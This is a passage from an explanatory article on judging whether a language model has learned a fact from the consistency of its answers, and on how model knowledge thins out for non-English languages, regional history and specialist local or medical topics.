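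Getting the same answer repeatedly is much stronger evidence that a model has learned a fact if its guesses would otherwise vary. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has learned a fact, and that it always gives the same answer if it has. If it hasn't learned a birthday, it picks evenly among 20 dates, so three guesses match once in 400 times. Three matching birthdays then raise the chance that it has learned the birthday to 99.8%. If it hasn't learned a villager's occupation, it answers "peasant" 80% of the time, so all three guesses are "peasant" 51% of the time. Three answers of "peasant" then raise the chance that it has learned the occupation to only about 66%.

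Even perfect agreement can't reveal a falsehood that the model has learned, such as a common myth or the name of last year's coach.

The choice of model matters too. By the estimates above, Gemini 4 Carbon's answers on AA-Omniscience were wrong about 7% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5's about 21% of the time, before any of these checks. Those questions cover many topics, so the error rates for obscure subjects alone could be quite different.

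### Whose facts are rare

Facts that are rare in training text are often common knowledge in some part of the world. Badhe and colleagues describe a test in which models accurately ranked American holidays by popularity but did much worse on important events in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. They also cite studies in which models confused the histories of different Indigenous peoples or applied Western norms to other places.

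The gap is wider in some languages. Models perform badly in Amharic and Sepedi, partly because they have little text to learn from and partly because systems designed around English split words in these languages into many small pieces. Models also know less about the history of communities whose records reached the internet late or only in part.

Within rich countries, the tail includes much local and specialist knowledge. Badhe and colleagues report that models which do well on bar exam questions often invent local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. In a medical test, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant symptoms, possibly because they knew too little about the diseases.

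Most of these studies measure overall performance, so they don't separate missing facts from weak language skills or poor reasoning. The survey they come from also covers many kinds of test, so it's hard to judge how large the gap is for plain factual questions.

Someone in Addis Ababa may reasonably consider a national holiday very well known and trust a model's answer about it, even though the model's training data included little on it. Page views on the English Wikipedia would be a better check than the person's own sense of what is famous. The natural next step is to search, but if there are few pages about the holiday online, the search will have less to find too.
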